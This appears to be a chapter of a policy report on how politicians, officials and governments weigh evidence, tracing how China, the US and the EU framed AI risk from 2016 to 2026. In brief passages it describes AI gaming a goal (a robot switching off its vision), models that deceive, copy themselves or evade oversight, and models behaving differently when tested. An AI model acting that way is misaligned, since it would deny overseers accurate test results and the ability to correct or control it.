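The councillors knew the figures were fictitious and lost nothing by answering wrongly, so some may have used the question to express a political opinion. Others may have drawn on what they already knew about public and private services, although they were told to use only the table. A natural remedy is to make people justify their answers. Christensen and Moynihan (2020) tried this on Danish politicians and citizens in *Motivated reasoning and policy information* and found the politicians more resistant to correction than the citizens.

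Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the original Danish team, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few politicians can stay credible if they deny clear evidence year after year. Their experiments could not test this, but it fits the British government's slow retreat over acid rain.

Civil servants can also misread evidence on political questions, though their job is to be impartial. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's aid department, DfID. Each saw a small table of results. For a randomly chosen fifth, the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and for the rest it showed whether a higher minimum wage raised the incomes of the poor. Both versions used the same numbers, chosen so that a hasty comparison gave the wrong answer.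 Of the staff shown the skin cream table, 65 percent answered correctly, compared with 45 percent of those shown the minimum wage table, which is worse than guessing.

Political conviction explains only part of that 20-point gap. When the table showed that a higher minimum wage had reduced the incomes of the poor, the staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read it correctly. When the table showed the opposite, those who most favoured unequal incomes were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly. The minimum wage question also described a more complicated study, which may account for some of the rest of the gap.

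Wording affected answers even more than politics did. Banuri and colleagues asked staff to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same average result. When the question described lives saved, 22 percent chose the gamble, compared with 65 percent when it described deaths. Neither answer is wrong, but an adviser's recommendation should not depend on the briefing's wording.

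In a small follow-up, 81 DfID economists answered alone in the morning, and most answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy in reading the tables rose by 12 percent, though some of that gain may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording.

### Good results that nobody uses

Officials can also understand and believe a result and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice to people with unpaid traffic fines. Conditions for using the results were close to ideal, because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the evidence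 came from each city's own residents.

Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested idea in 20 of 73 cases, or 27 percent. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of the ideas that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 percent of those that had made things worse. They adopted ideas with larger effects somewhat more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

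Whether a city kept the new wording depended most on whether it had already been sending the letter before the trial. Cities kept the wording in 67 percent of cases (14 of 21) when they had already been sending the letter, but in only 12 percent (6 of 52) when the letter had been created for the trial. Academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a schedule for it, and only has to change the text.

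Whether a trial used an existing letter was not random, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. But the gap persisted within individual cities, so better-run cities don't explain it. It also persisted for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so the price of postage doesn't explain it either. When the researchers asked city staff what would have helped, staff most emphasized leaders making adoption a priority and rated stronger evidence among the least useful things.

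If national governments behave the same way, a test result is more likely to change policy where officials already have a procedure for acting on it, such as a licence they can refuse or a scheduled review like the Montreal Protocol's.

### Evidence from a rival

All of these officials were judging cheap domestic policies, and none had reason to suspect that the people supplying the evidence wanted to harm their country. The Brazilian mayors heard about tax letters at a convention run by their own association. Hjort and colleagues warn that the mayors might have responded differently to the same findings from another source, but they did not test this by varying the source.

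Suppose the official in the enrolment example also distrusts whoever ran the trial, and thinks they may have shaded the result in either direction, with a standard deviation of 4 points. That adds 16 to the variance of the result, raising it from 4 to 20. *k* falls to 1 ÷ 21, and a finding of 4 points moves the official's belief from 2 to only 2.1. It is therefore reasonable to ignore most of what a suspected cheat reports, though this would look much like stubbornness to the other side. Albert Latter responded in roughly this way to the Soviet account of the Kirgizia explosion.

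The experiments also leave out most of what governments could lose by accepting evidence. Hjort and colleagues compare Brazilian mayors to heads of state because a mayor can decide a great deal alone. But a mayor can start sending reminder letters without making the town weaker than its neighbours. A president who accepts a rival's evidence about a weapon or a technology may have to give up an advantage.

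None of these experiments used evidence about the dangers of AI either. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen came closer in a study listed in the review by DellaVigna and colleagues. They trained 301 Pakistani deputy ministers in AI and measured their support for AI in policy. An official could support using AI in government and still think it dangerous, so we could infer little from the ministers' support about how they would react to a test in which a model broke into a power company's network.

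## 2016 to 2024: how China, the United States and Europe first described AI risk

China, the United States and the European Union published their first major AI policies between 2016 and 2019, before any of them had an institute to test models for dangerous abilities. Officials relied on journalism, expert opinion and their existing fears about technology, and each government worried about different things. In 2023 and 2024 all three added loss of control and weapons misuse to their official texts, still with very little evidence from tests.

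### China: stability, control and growth

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan deals with research, industry and skilled workers. The opening list of dangers takes up only a few lines in the *Full Translation* (2017) published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The drafters feared that AI would change employment, unsettle legal and social ideas, violate privacy and complicate international relations, and that these effects could disturb the economy and "social stability". They cited no studies for these risks, and told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics later.

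The drafters also saw AI as a tool for keeping society stable. They hoped it would help officials to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and act early. They called for "safe, reliable, and controllable development", meaning that the state should be able to steer the technology. They came closer to describing a loss of control over AI when they named "robot alienation" as a problem for international study, but they didn't explain the term.

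In June 2019 an expert committee appointed by the Chinese government published eight AI principles, beginning with "harmony and friendliness". In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the committee asks developers to eliminate bias and researchers to anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". In its ethics norms of September 2021, the committee wrote more directly that AI should be "always under human control" and that people should be able to shut down an AI system at any time.

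The committee was probably thinking mostly of ordinary products here, since the neighbouring lines concern a user's right to refuse an AI service or stop using it, although this looks like an early warning about loss of control. The committee said it had considered public concerns about privacy and discrimination, but named no research. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a Georgetown University centre, notes that the norms include no penalties or means of enforcement.

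### The United States: innovation and civil rights

The Obama administration's main document was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Officials wrote it after five public workshops and 161 written submissions, and gave far more evidence than Chinese officials did. On discrimination, they cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which suggested that software used by some judges gave racially biased risk scores. They also cited a report by the research group Upturn that questioned the fairness of software for predicting crime.

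They borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to explain how bias can arise unintentionally. Suppose a website trains software to spot false names, and the software learns that a unique first name is probably invented. It will then wrongly flag people from a small ethnic minority with its own first names more often than other people, because fewer of them share each name.

The council also considered whether machines might one day escape human control. It agreed with most experts in industry that human-level AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified, namely deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones.

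That is a good argument for precautions that help in both cases, but not for measures that make sense mainly if the fears are justified, such as requiring companies to report when they train very large models. President Biden imposed that requirement seven years later.

In discussing safety, the council drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that describes an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. The example shows how a badly chosen goal could produce unwanted behaviour, but nobody had measured how often this happened in real systems.

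President Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 put more weight on American leadership and removing barriers to innovation. *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) compared an Obama-era research plan with two Trump-era documents based on it, and found that the words "American" and "leadership" were significantly more frequent in both Trump-era documents.

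In his 2020 order, Trump treated public trust largely as a condition for using more AI. Chinese officials had reasoned similarly in a 2018 white paper on technical standards. They wrote that the public must trust that the benefits of AI far outweigh the harms: "Only then is it possible to develop AI" (DigiChina's translation).

The Biden administration made discrimination a central concern again. In October 2022 White House science officials published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of five protections. "You should not face discrimination by algorithms," they wrote. They supported the list with documented cases, including a sepsis prediction tool, adopted by hundreds of hospitals, that an independent study had found less accurate than its developer claimed.

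NIST, the federal standards agency, followed in January 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It covers safety, security, privacy and harmful bias, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Neither document describes an AI system's escape from human control as a separate danger.

### Europe: fundamental rights and product safety

European officials started from rights that their citizens already had. In April 2019, 52 experts chosen by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which they justified more by rights and principles than by measurements of harm. They based four principles on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They turned these into seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination.

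Trump's 2020 order was also about "trustworthy" AI, but, as Hine and Floridi point out, it repeatedly told agencies to apply its principles only "to the extent practicable". The European experts had commercial aims too, hoping that trustworthy products would give companies a competitive advantage.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law, the AI Act. It borrowed its method from product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a lift or a toy meets certain requirements before selling it. The Commission sorted AI systems by what people use them for:

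| Risk category | Examples in the 2021 proposal | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
| High | Software that screens job applicants or marks exams; safety parts of machines | Checks before sale, records, human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
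| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No new duties |

In the *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) that accompanied the proposal, the European Commission said it would also revise existing product-safety and liability laws so that the rules for AI would fit with those for other goods.

This system works best when a product has a specific purpose. The same general-purpose model can mark exams, write advertisements and help a hacker, but the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models.

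### Culture or political interest?

Hine and Floridi asked why the American and Chinese approaches differed. They studied 16 American documents, four national Chinese ones and 28 from Chinese provinces and cities. In each document, they looked for words that were common there but rare in the others. Seven such words appeared in at least three-quarters of the national Chinese documents, and none appeared in that share of the American ones. Hine and Floridi concluded that Chinese policy was more consistent.

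The comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because to appear in three-quarters of a country's documents, a word needed to be in only three Chinese documents but in 12 American ones, which were written under three presidents and partly by Congress. The local Chinese documents were consistent in a different way. They contained more than 400 passages that closely matched the national action plan, including some that local officials had copied whole. Hine and Floridi suspect that some local governments were only displaying loyalty.

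They also found that American officials wrote about China far more than Chinese officials wrote about the United States. A national security commission set up by Congress mentioned China 205 times in its 2021 report. Only one of the four national Chinese documents mentioned the United States, mostly in discussions of technical standards. But Chinese officials were also thinking about rivals. The 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and described a gap between China and developed countries.

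Hine and Floridi traced the differences to philosophy. They argued that the Protestant work ethic and national pride in feats of engineering led Americans to trust individuals and markets, while Confucian ideas of harmony, in which a ruler guides society as a father guides a family, led Chinese officials to steer technology themselves. They cited, for example, draft Chinese rules from 2021 that would have stopped companies from using recommendation algorithms to upset social order or encourage addiction.

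Their own evidence fits this explanation badly. American policy changed under each of three presidents within about five years, while the country's religious heritage stayed the same. They acknowledge that China's ambition to lead the world does not fit an inward-looking Confucianism, and that its mass surveillance has more to do with the government's desire to keep power than with Confucianism.

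Political interest explains much of the pattern more simply. A ruling party that does not face competitive elections has much to fear from unrest. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes Chinese leaders worried that unemployment and changing social ethics could undermine stability and national security. American officials had to satisfy both successful technology companies and voters concerned about civil rights, and the balance between them shifted when the president changed.

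### A large test of face recognition

American officials did have extensive measurements of one ethical harm, face recognition that works less well for some groups than for others. NIST had studied these differences as early as 2002. In Biometric Update's *NIST’s Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution*, the head of NIST's testing says that academic reports later drew policymakers' attention to the problem and prompted NIST to investigate it directly.

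Two of the best-known academic studies had tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, but critics used the results against software that recognises individuals, which works differently. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested recognition software directly, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had records of race, so for the other collections they compared people by country of birth.

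A face recognition program converts each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the program reports a match. A false negative occurs when the program fails to match two pictures of the same person, who can often try again. A false positive occurs when it matches pictures of two different people, which might let an impostor through a gate or lead police to accuse the wrong person.

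Most operators use one threshold for everybody. If a program gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another, the first group will have more false positives.

Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. If a program wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different Eastern Europeans, a hundredfold difference would mean it wrongly matched one in 100 pairs for the worst-affected group. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

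Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Developers' training photographs are a likely reason, though NIST did not design the test to find causes. Some very accurate database-search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. In its public summary, NIST stressed that results depended on the algorithm, its use and the data.

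Both sides in the policy debate found support in the results. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argued that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small differences" and that critics had judged the technology by its weaker examples. Bennie Thompson, then chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether it should stop using such algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Panel Asks DHS to Shed Light on Face Recognition*. The border agency defended its system and described its safeguards, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*.

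ITIF asked what the technology could do at its best, while Thompson wanted to know whether the government's own systems were safe to use. Grother and colleagues could not fully answer Thompson because they had tested prototypes, some of which were not finished products. They advised each agency to use its own photographs to test the algorithms it had deployed.

NIST's facial recognition test influenced the debate much more than it did federal law. In 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights was still recommending that NIST create a testing procedure for agencies and that Congress give victims of misuse a legal remedy, according to Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights*. NIST could publish error rates but had no power to withdraw a program. The government had a useful result but no routine way to act on it, like the American cities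 that tested new letters and then didn't send them.

European lawmakers went further, objecting to more than inaccuracy. In *Recital 32* of the AI Act's preamble, as published by the European Commission, they first object that live face recognition makes people feel constantly watched and may discourage them from gathering in public. Greater accuracy would not remove that objection and might strengthen it. They also warn that inaccurate systems can have discriminatory effects, but they don't cite NIST or any other tester.

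The ban also has a limited scope and broad exemptions, according to Zulehner's (2024) analysis of the Act. Most face recognition falls into the high-risk category, for which the law sets technical requirements and requires an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

### Loss of control and weapons enter the texts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and prominent researchers soon warned governments about much more capable systems. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told a US Senate committee that loss of control might be possible "in as little as a few years". Dario Amodei, who had led the 2016 paper on the cleaning robot and now ran the AI company Anthropic, also testified. He said that a powerful enough AI without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole.

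*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements like these from both countries. For example, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Wasil and Durgin searched for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the concern existed in both countries but not how common it was.

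Between October 2023 and November 2024, officials included the concern in at least seven texts. They cited no study or test to show how likely the dangers were, but in most of the texts they asked for new evidence.

| Date | Text | Legal force | New evidence requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | None | Testing and assessment by level of risk |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Orders to agencies, reporting duties for some companies | A study of weapons misuse; companies' test results |
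| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | None | An international scientific report |
| Early 2024 | TC260's security requirements for generative AI | Technical standard | No test of loss of control |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Binding law | Evaluations by developers |
| September 2024 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Voluntary | Testing and assessment by level of risk |
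| November 2024 | Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons | None | None |

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative the day after Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The initiative supported keeping AI under human control, but much of it concerned access. It called for open-source sharing and a UN institution to govern AI, and objected to countries obstructing one another's AI development. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, had found similar concerns in Chinese expert writing from 2023, including a fear that generative AI would divide the world into "haves and have-nots".

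Biden's order of 30 October contained the most specific American description of the new dangers. It defined dangerous models by three abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human oversight through deception. It also required companies to report training any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Much of the order still dealt with the older American concerns of discrimination, privacy and jobs.

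The British government invited other governments to Bletchley Park that November. In a discussion paper published beforehand, its officials acknowledged that many experts considered loss of control very unlikely, while others thought it a real possibility. The Bletchley Declaration did not mention this disagreement. Its signatories warned that substantial risks could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They also supported the expert review, led by Bengio, that became the International AI Safety Report.

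EU legislators soon used nearly the same phrase as the declaration in the preamble to the AI Act, a binding law. They attributed it to "international approaches", using the agreement governments had reached at a summit as a reason for concern. They also listed more specific dangers, such as help with weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves.

Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of Biden's threshold for reporting. Both thresholds measure danger only indirectly, because more computing tends to make models more capable but does not show what a particular model can do. The Act therefore also requires developers of models classed as posing systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties did not apply until August 2025.

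In early 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 described the risk of losing control of AI, but gave companies much clearer instructions about political content. It told providers of generative AI to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It told them to suspend a user who entered three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. This fits Arcesati and Creemers' finding that Beijing gave priority to threats to the regime, including undesirable content.

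TC260 went further in September 2024 with the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times, the drafters said they could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. They gave no probability and listed this danger under ethical risks, with discrimination and disruption of the social order, so it added to China's older framing of risk.

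The Chinese drafters' description of weapons misuse was less original. Like Biden's order, it warned that AI could help non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire" and use weapons, and that attackers could automate the discovery of software flaws. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and the drafters had apparently read the American text and borrowed from it. The two governments' agreement is therefore weaker evidence that each had examined the danger for itself.

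Biden and Xi agreed in Peru on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required little change from the United States, which had adopted a similar policy in 2022. The two leaders did not say how either country could check the other's compliance. In 1958, by contrast, American and Soviet leaders asked scientists how to police a nuclear test ban before they tried to negotiate one.

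### The first government testers

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The United States put its institute inside NIST, the agency that had tested face recognition. In its strategy, the American institute said it wanted to lead an "inclusive, international network on the science of AI safety", as Wasil and Durgin report. China was not a member when the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024.

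The two institutes also began to test models together. In November 2024 they published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. They examined how well the models could help with biological research, hack and develop software. These were early joint evaluations, but the two countries were close allies that already agreed on which dangers to look for. Trump took office in January 2025.

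## 2025 to February 2026: US policy turns to competition while Chinese and European risk lists grow

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, AI companies no longer had to tell the US government about their largest training runs or share their safety test results. Three days later, Trump told his advisers to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. He offered no new evidence that the dangers in Biden's order were smaller than officials had thought.

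Vice President JD Vance explained the new priorities at a summit in Paris on 11 February, stressing the dangers of too much regulation and reliance on a rival. He said regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. He ended with a jibe at China, warning that partnerships with "authoritarian" regimes never pay off in the long term, as Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports.

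The summit's organisers asked governments to sign a statement calling for AI that is inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain at first gave no reason, but a government spokesperson later said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vance thought governments worried too much about AI, whereas British officials thought the statement left out some of the most serious worries. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that a narrower focus on security risks might be more practical.

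### What Washington still wanted to test

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* the following month. Most of its proposals were about removing regulations, building data centres faster and selling American AI to allies.

America's AI Action Plan still warned that the most advanced models might create new national security risks by helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It told CAISI to test for these risks with AI companies. It also called for firms that make DNA to order to screen their customers, so that nobody could easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

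The Action Plan dealt with loss of control less directly. It proposed research into how AI systems work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces could not rely on systems whose behaviour was hard to predict. Biden's order had listed a model's ability to escape human oversight among the things that made it dangerous, while the Action Plan treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI more widely.

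The biggest change was in how US policy treated ethical harms. America's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Bias remained a concern, but Trump's officials worried about chatbots with a political slant, whereas Biden's had worried about software that discriminates against job applicants or patients.

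Some American states continued to legislate on the risks that the White House now played down. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes laws that California and New York passed that year. Large developers in California must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but he generally cannot override them without Congress.

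Officials in Sacramento and Washington could read the same published tests of the same companies' models, so their disagreement is more likely to come from differences in values, interests and institutions than from a lack of facts.

### Britain drops "safety" from the name

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

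The timing suggests that ministers wanted to stay close to Washington, but the institute's work changed less than its new name implied. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In July it announced a £15 million research programme on making advanced AI systems behave as their developers intend. British officials had excluded some ethical harms from the institute's public purpose but continued to fund research on loss of control.

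### Europe's four compulsory worries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but legislators left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties under the Act.

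Signatories must look for systemic risks of any kind, including risks to fundamental rights, but they must always consider four in particular, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets out. The drafters gave a reason for each of the four.

| Risk | Why the drafters included it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | A model could make such weapons much easier to build or use, or make an attack more damaging |
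| Loss of control | People might be unable to direct, change or shut down a model that deceives them, copies itself or seeks power |
| Cyber offence | A model could find software flaws and write attack code automatically, including for attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | A model could deceive or persuade large populations or powerful officials without their noticing, which threatens democracy and rights |

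These reasons describe how each kind of harm could happen, but not how likely it is. Instead, the drafters required companies to produce better evidence. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a company must define risk tiers based on its models' measurable abilities. At least one tier must describe abilities that current models do not have, and the company must estimate when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. Companies must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

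Misuse and loss of control now made up most of the risks that developers of the largest models had to assess in every case. This was a large change from the product-safety law that European officials had proposed in 2021, though the Act's rules on uses such as hiring and policing still covered the older concerns.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. American companies thus promised European regulators that they would examine loss of control, while their own government mostly described it as a research problem. They had a commercial reason to sign, because they wanted to sell in Europe and the code was a relatively clear way to comply with the law.

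### China prepares for an AI emergency

Chinese leaders began to discuss AI as a possible cause of emergencies. In February 2025 the Communist Party and the government issued a new national emergency plan that mentioned AI. In April Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

The text of the plan, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters". AI safety appears once, in a long list of things that officials should monitor, along with the weather, forests, plant pests and unusual movements in financial markets. It is not in the plan's list of emergencies, which does include cybersecurity and data security incidents and assigns them to the national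 internet regulator. The plan also names no one to lead the response to an AI emergency. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The plan does show that Chinese leaders wanted early warnings about AI, which is a modest change.

In September 2025, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published more detailed guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. It sorted incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. It told companies to prepare for incidents, monitor what users type and what models answer, respond quickly, and review their performance afterward.

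Other Chinese standards still dealt mostly with older concerns. An April 2025 national standard on the security of generative AI services covers 31 risks, in areas such as illegal content, discrimination, unfair business practices and unreliable answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules mostly target content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

### The second edition of China's framework

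TC260 went furthest in the second edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 15 September 2025. The framework describes nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* presents the category of wider effects on society and the environment as new. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the first edition already covered some of these effects, such as job losses.

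The drafters also proposed grading risks on five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. For example, a capable model might write advertisements for one shop and also help run a province's electricity grid. Its intelligence is the same in both jobs, but the second is more sensitive and affects many more people, so it should get a higher grade. The EU instead has separate rules for risky uses and for very capable models.

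The framework does not yet specify what grade a regulator should give. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters left each sector's regulator to adapt it, and ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard.

The drafters warned of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They meant that extremists might get hold of the knowledge, so this is a misuse risk, even though the wording suggests loss of control of AI.

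The drafters were particularly worried about retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents while composing an answer. One of their remedies was to keep sensitive material out of training data. That could limit what a model learns in training, but it would not stop the model from looking the material up.

The drafters also discussed open-weight models at greater length. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The drafters again offered little remedy, saying only that developers should assess more carefully how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless consider the passage significant, because Chinese companies had released many of these models with the government's general support. The warning therefore went against the government's commercial interests, which makes it more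 credible as evidence of what Chinese specialists believed.

TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, it put human control first and wrote that people should keep "the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it proposed automatic cut-outs and a way to stop a system with one click. These measures would help an operator who runs the system on its own computers, but would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

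Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new edition a "major leap". He said its main aim had changed from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reports.

### Readers at home or abroad

The framework's value as evidence depends partly on its intended readers. If the drafters were writing mainly for foreigners, they may have included loss of control because it made China look responsible. If they were writing for Chinese officials and companies, the text is more likely to reflect what the drafters believed and to lead to rules.

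Sheehan and Singer find evidence for both. The drafters said the first edition was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and encourage agreement among governments. TC260 published official English translations of both editions, and the second calls for countries to share information about new AI threats. Chinese state media also promoted the framework abroad. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented it to English-language readers as a guide for international cooperation.

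But Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for domestic readers. TC260 released it at China's annual cybersecurity week, an event for a domestic audience, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. Within four months of the first edition, TC260 had also drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by autumn 2025 some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force.

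A text that China did write for foreigners supports their conclusion. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, the Chinese government launched its own plan for the world at a conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) has 13 points, mostly about innovation, infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. Its goals include "safety and controllability" and preventing misuse, but it mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. If Chinese officials had thought talking about catastrophe was the best way to impress foreigners, they would probably have done it there.

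The plan did contain two proposals that bear on shared evidence. It called for countries to build a system for testing AI risks and to share information about threats. It also proposed "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's tests. The second proposal appears in a passage about helping developing countries, with no details on who would run the tests or how anyone would check them.

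Even if the framework was meant for Chinese readers, it doesn't show which of the risks it lists the leadership cared about most. Controlling political content had been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer expected it to remain so. They also judged that China still gave more weight to developing AI than to its dangers.

### An expert report that governments do not vote on

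In January 2025, Yoshua Bengio's team published the first full edition of the scientific review that governments had requested at Bletchley Park in 2023. It drew on about 100 experts. They covered dangers from biological attacks to the loss of privacy, as Ali (2025) describes in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The team published a second edition in February 2026, and two shorter updates in between because AI was changing so quickly.

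The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews published research rather than running new tests. It summarises what the research supports, where it is weak and where experts disagree. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy, whereas national delegations on the UN's fallout committee voted in 1958 on what to recommend. The report's arrangement makes it harder for one government to block a finding, but a government that nominates a panel member has not agreed to accept the report's conclusions.

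In the first edition, the experts agreed that existing AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but they disagreed widely about the future. Some thought a loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. By the second edition, researchers had seen models do better at planning and at undermining oversight in experiments. The second edition still concluded that models were too limited to cause a loss of control, and experts still disagreed about how likely it was.

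They also reported that some models behaved differently when they were being tested. Bengio said that researchers had examined the reasoning that models write out before answering, and concluded that the difference was no coincidence. If a model hides an ability or behaves unusually well during a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Bengio's team called the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose costly rules against a danger that turns out to be small, or choose rules that do not work. If they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready. More research helps only if it arrives in time, which is difficult when models improve within months and laws take years. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol faced a similar choice, and they acted early and scheduled regular reviews.

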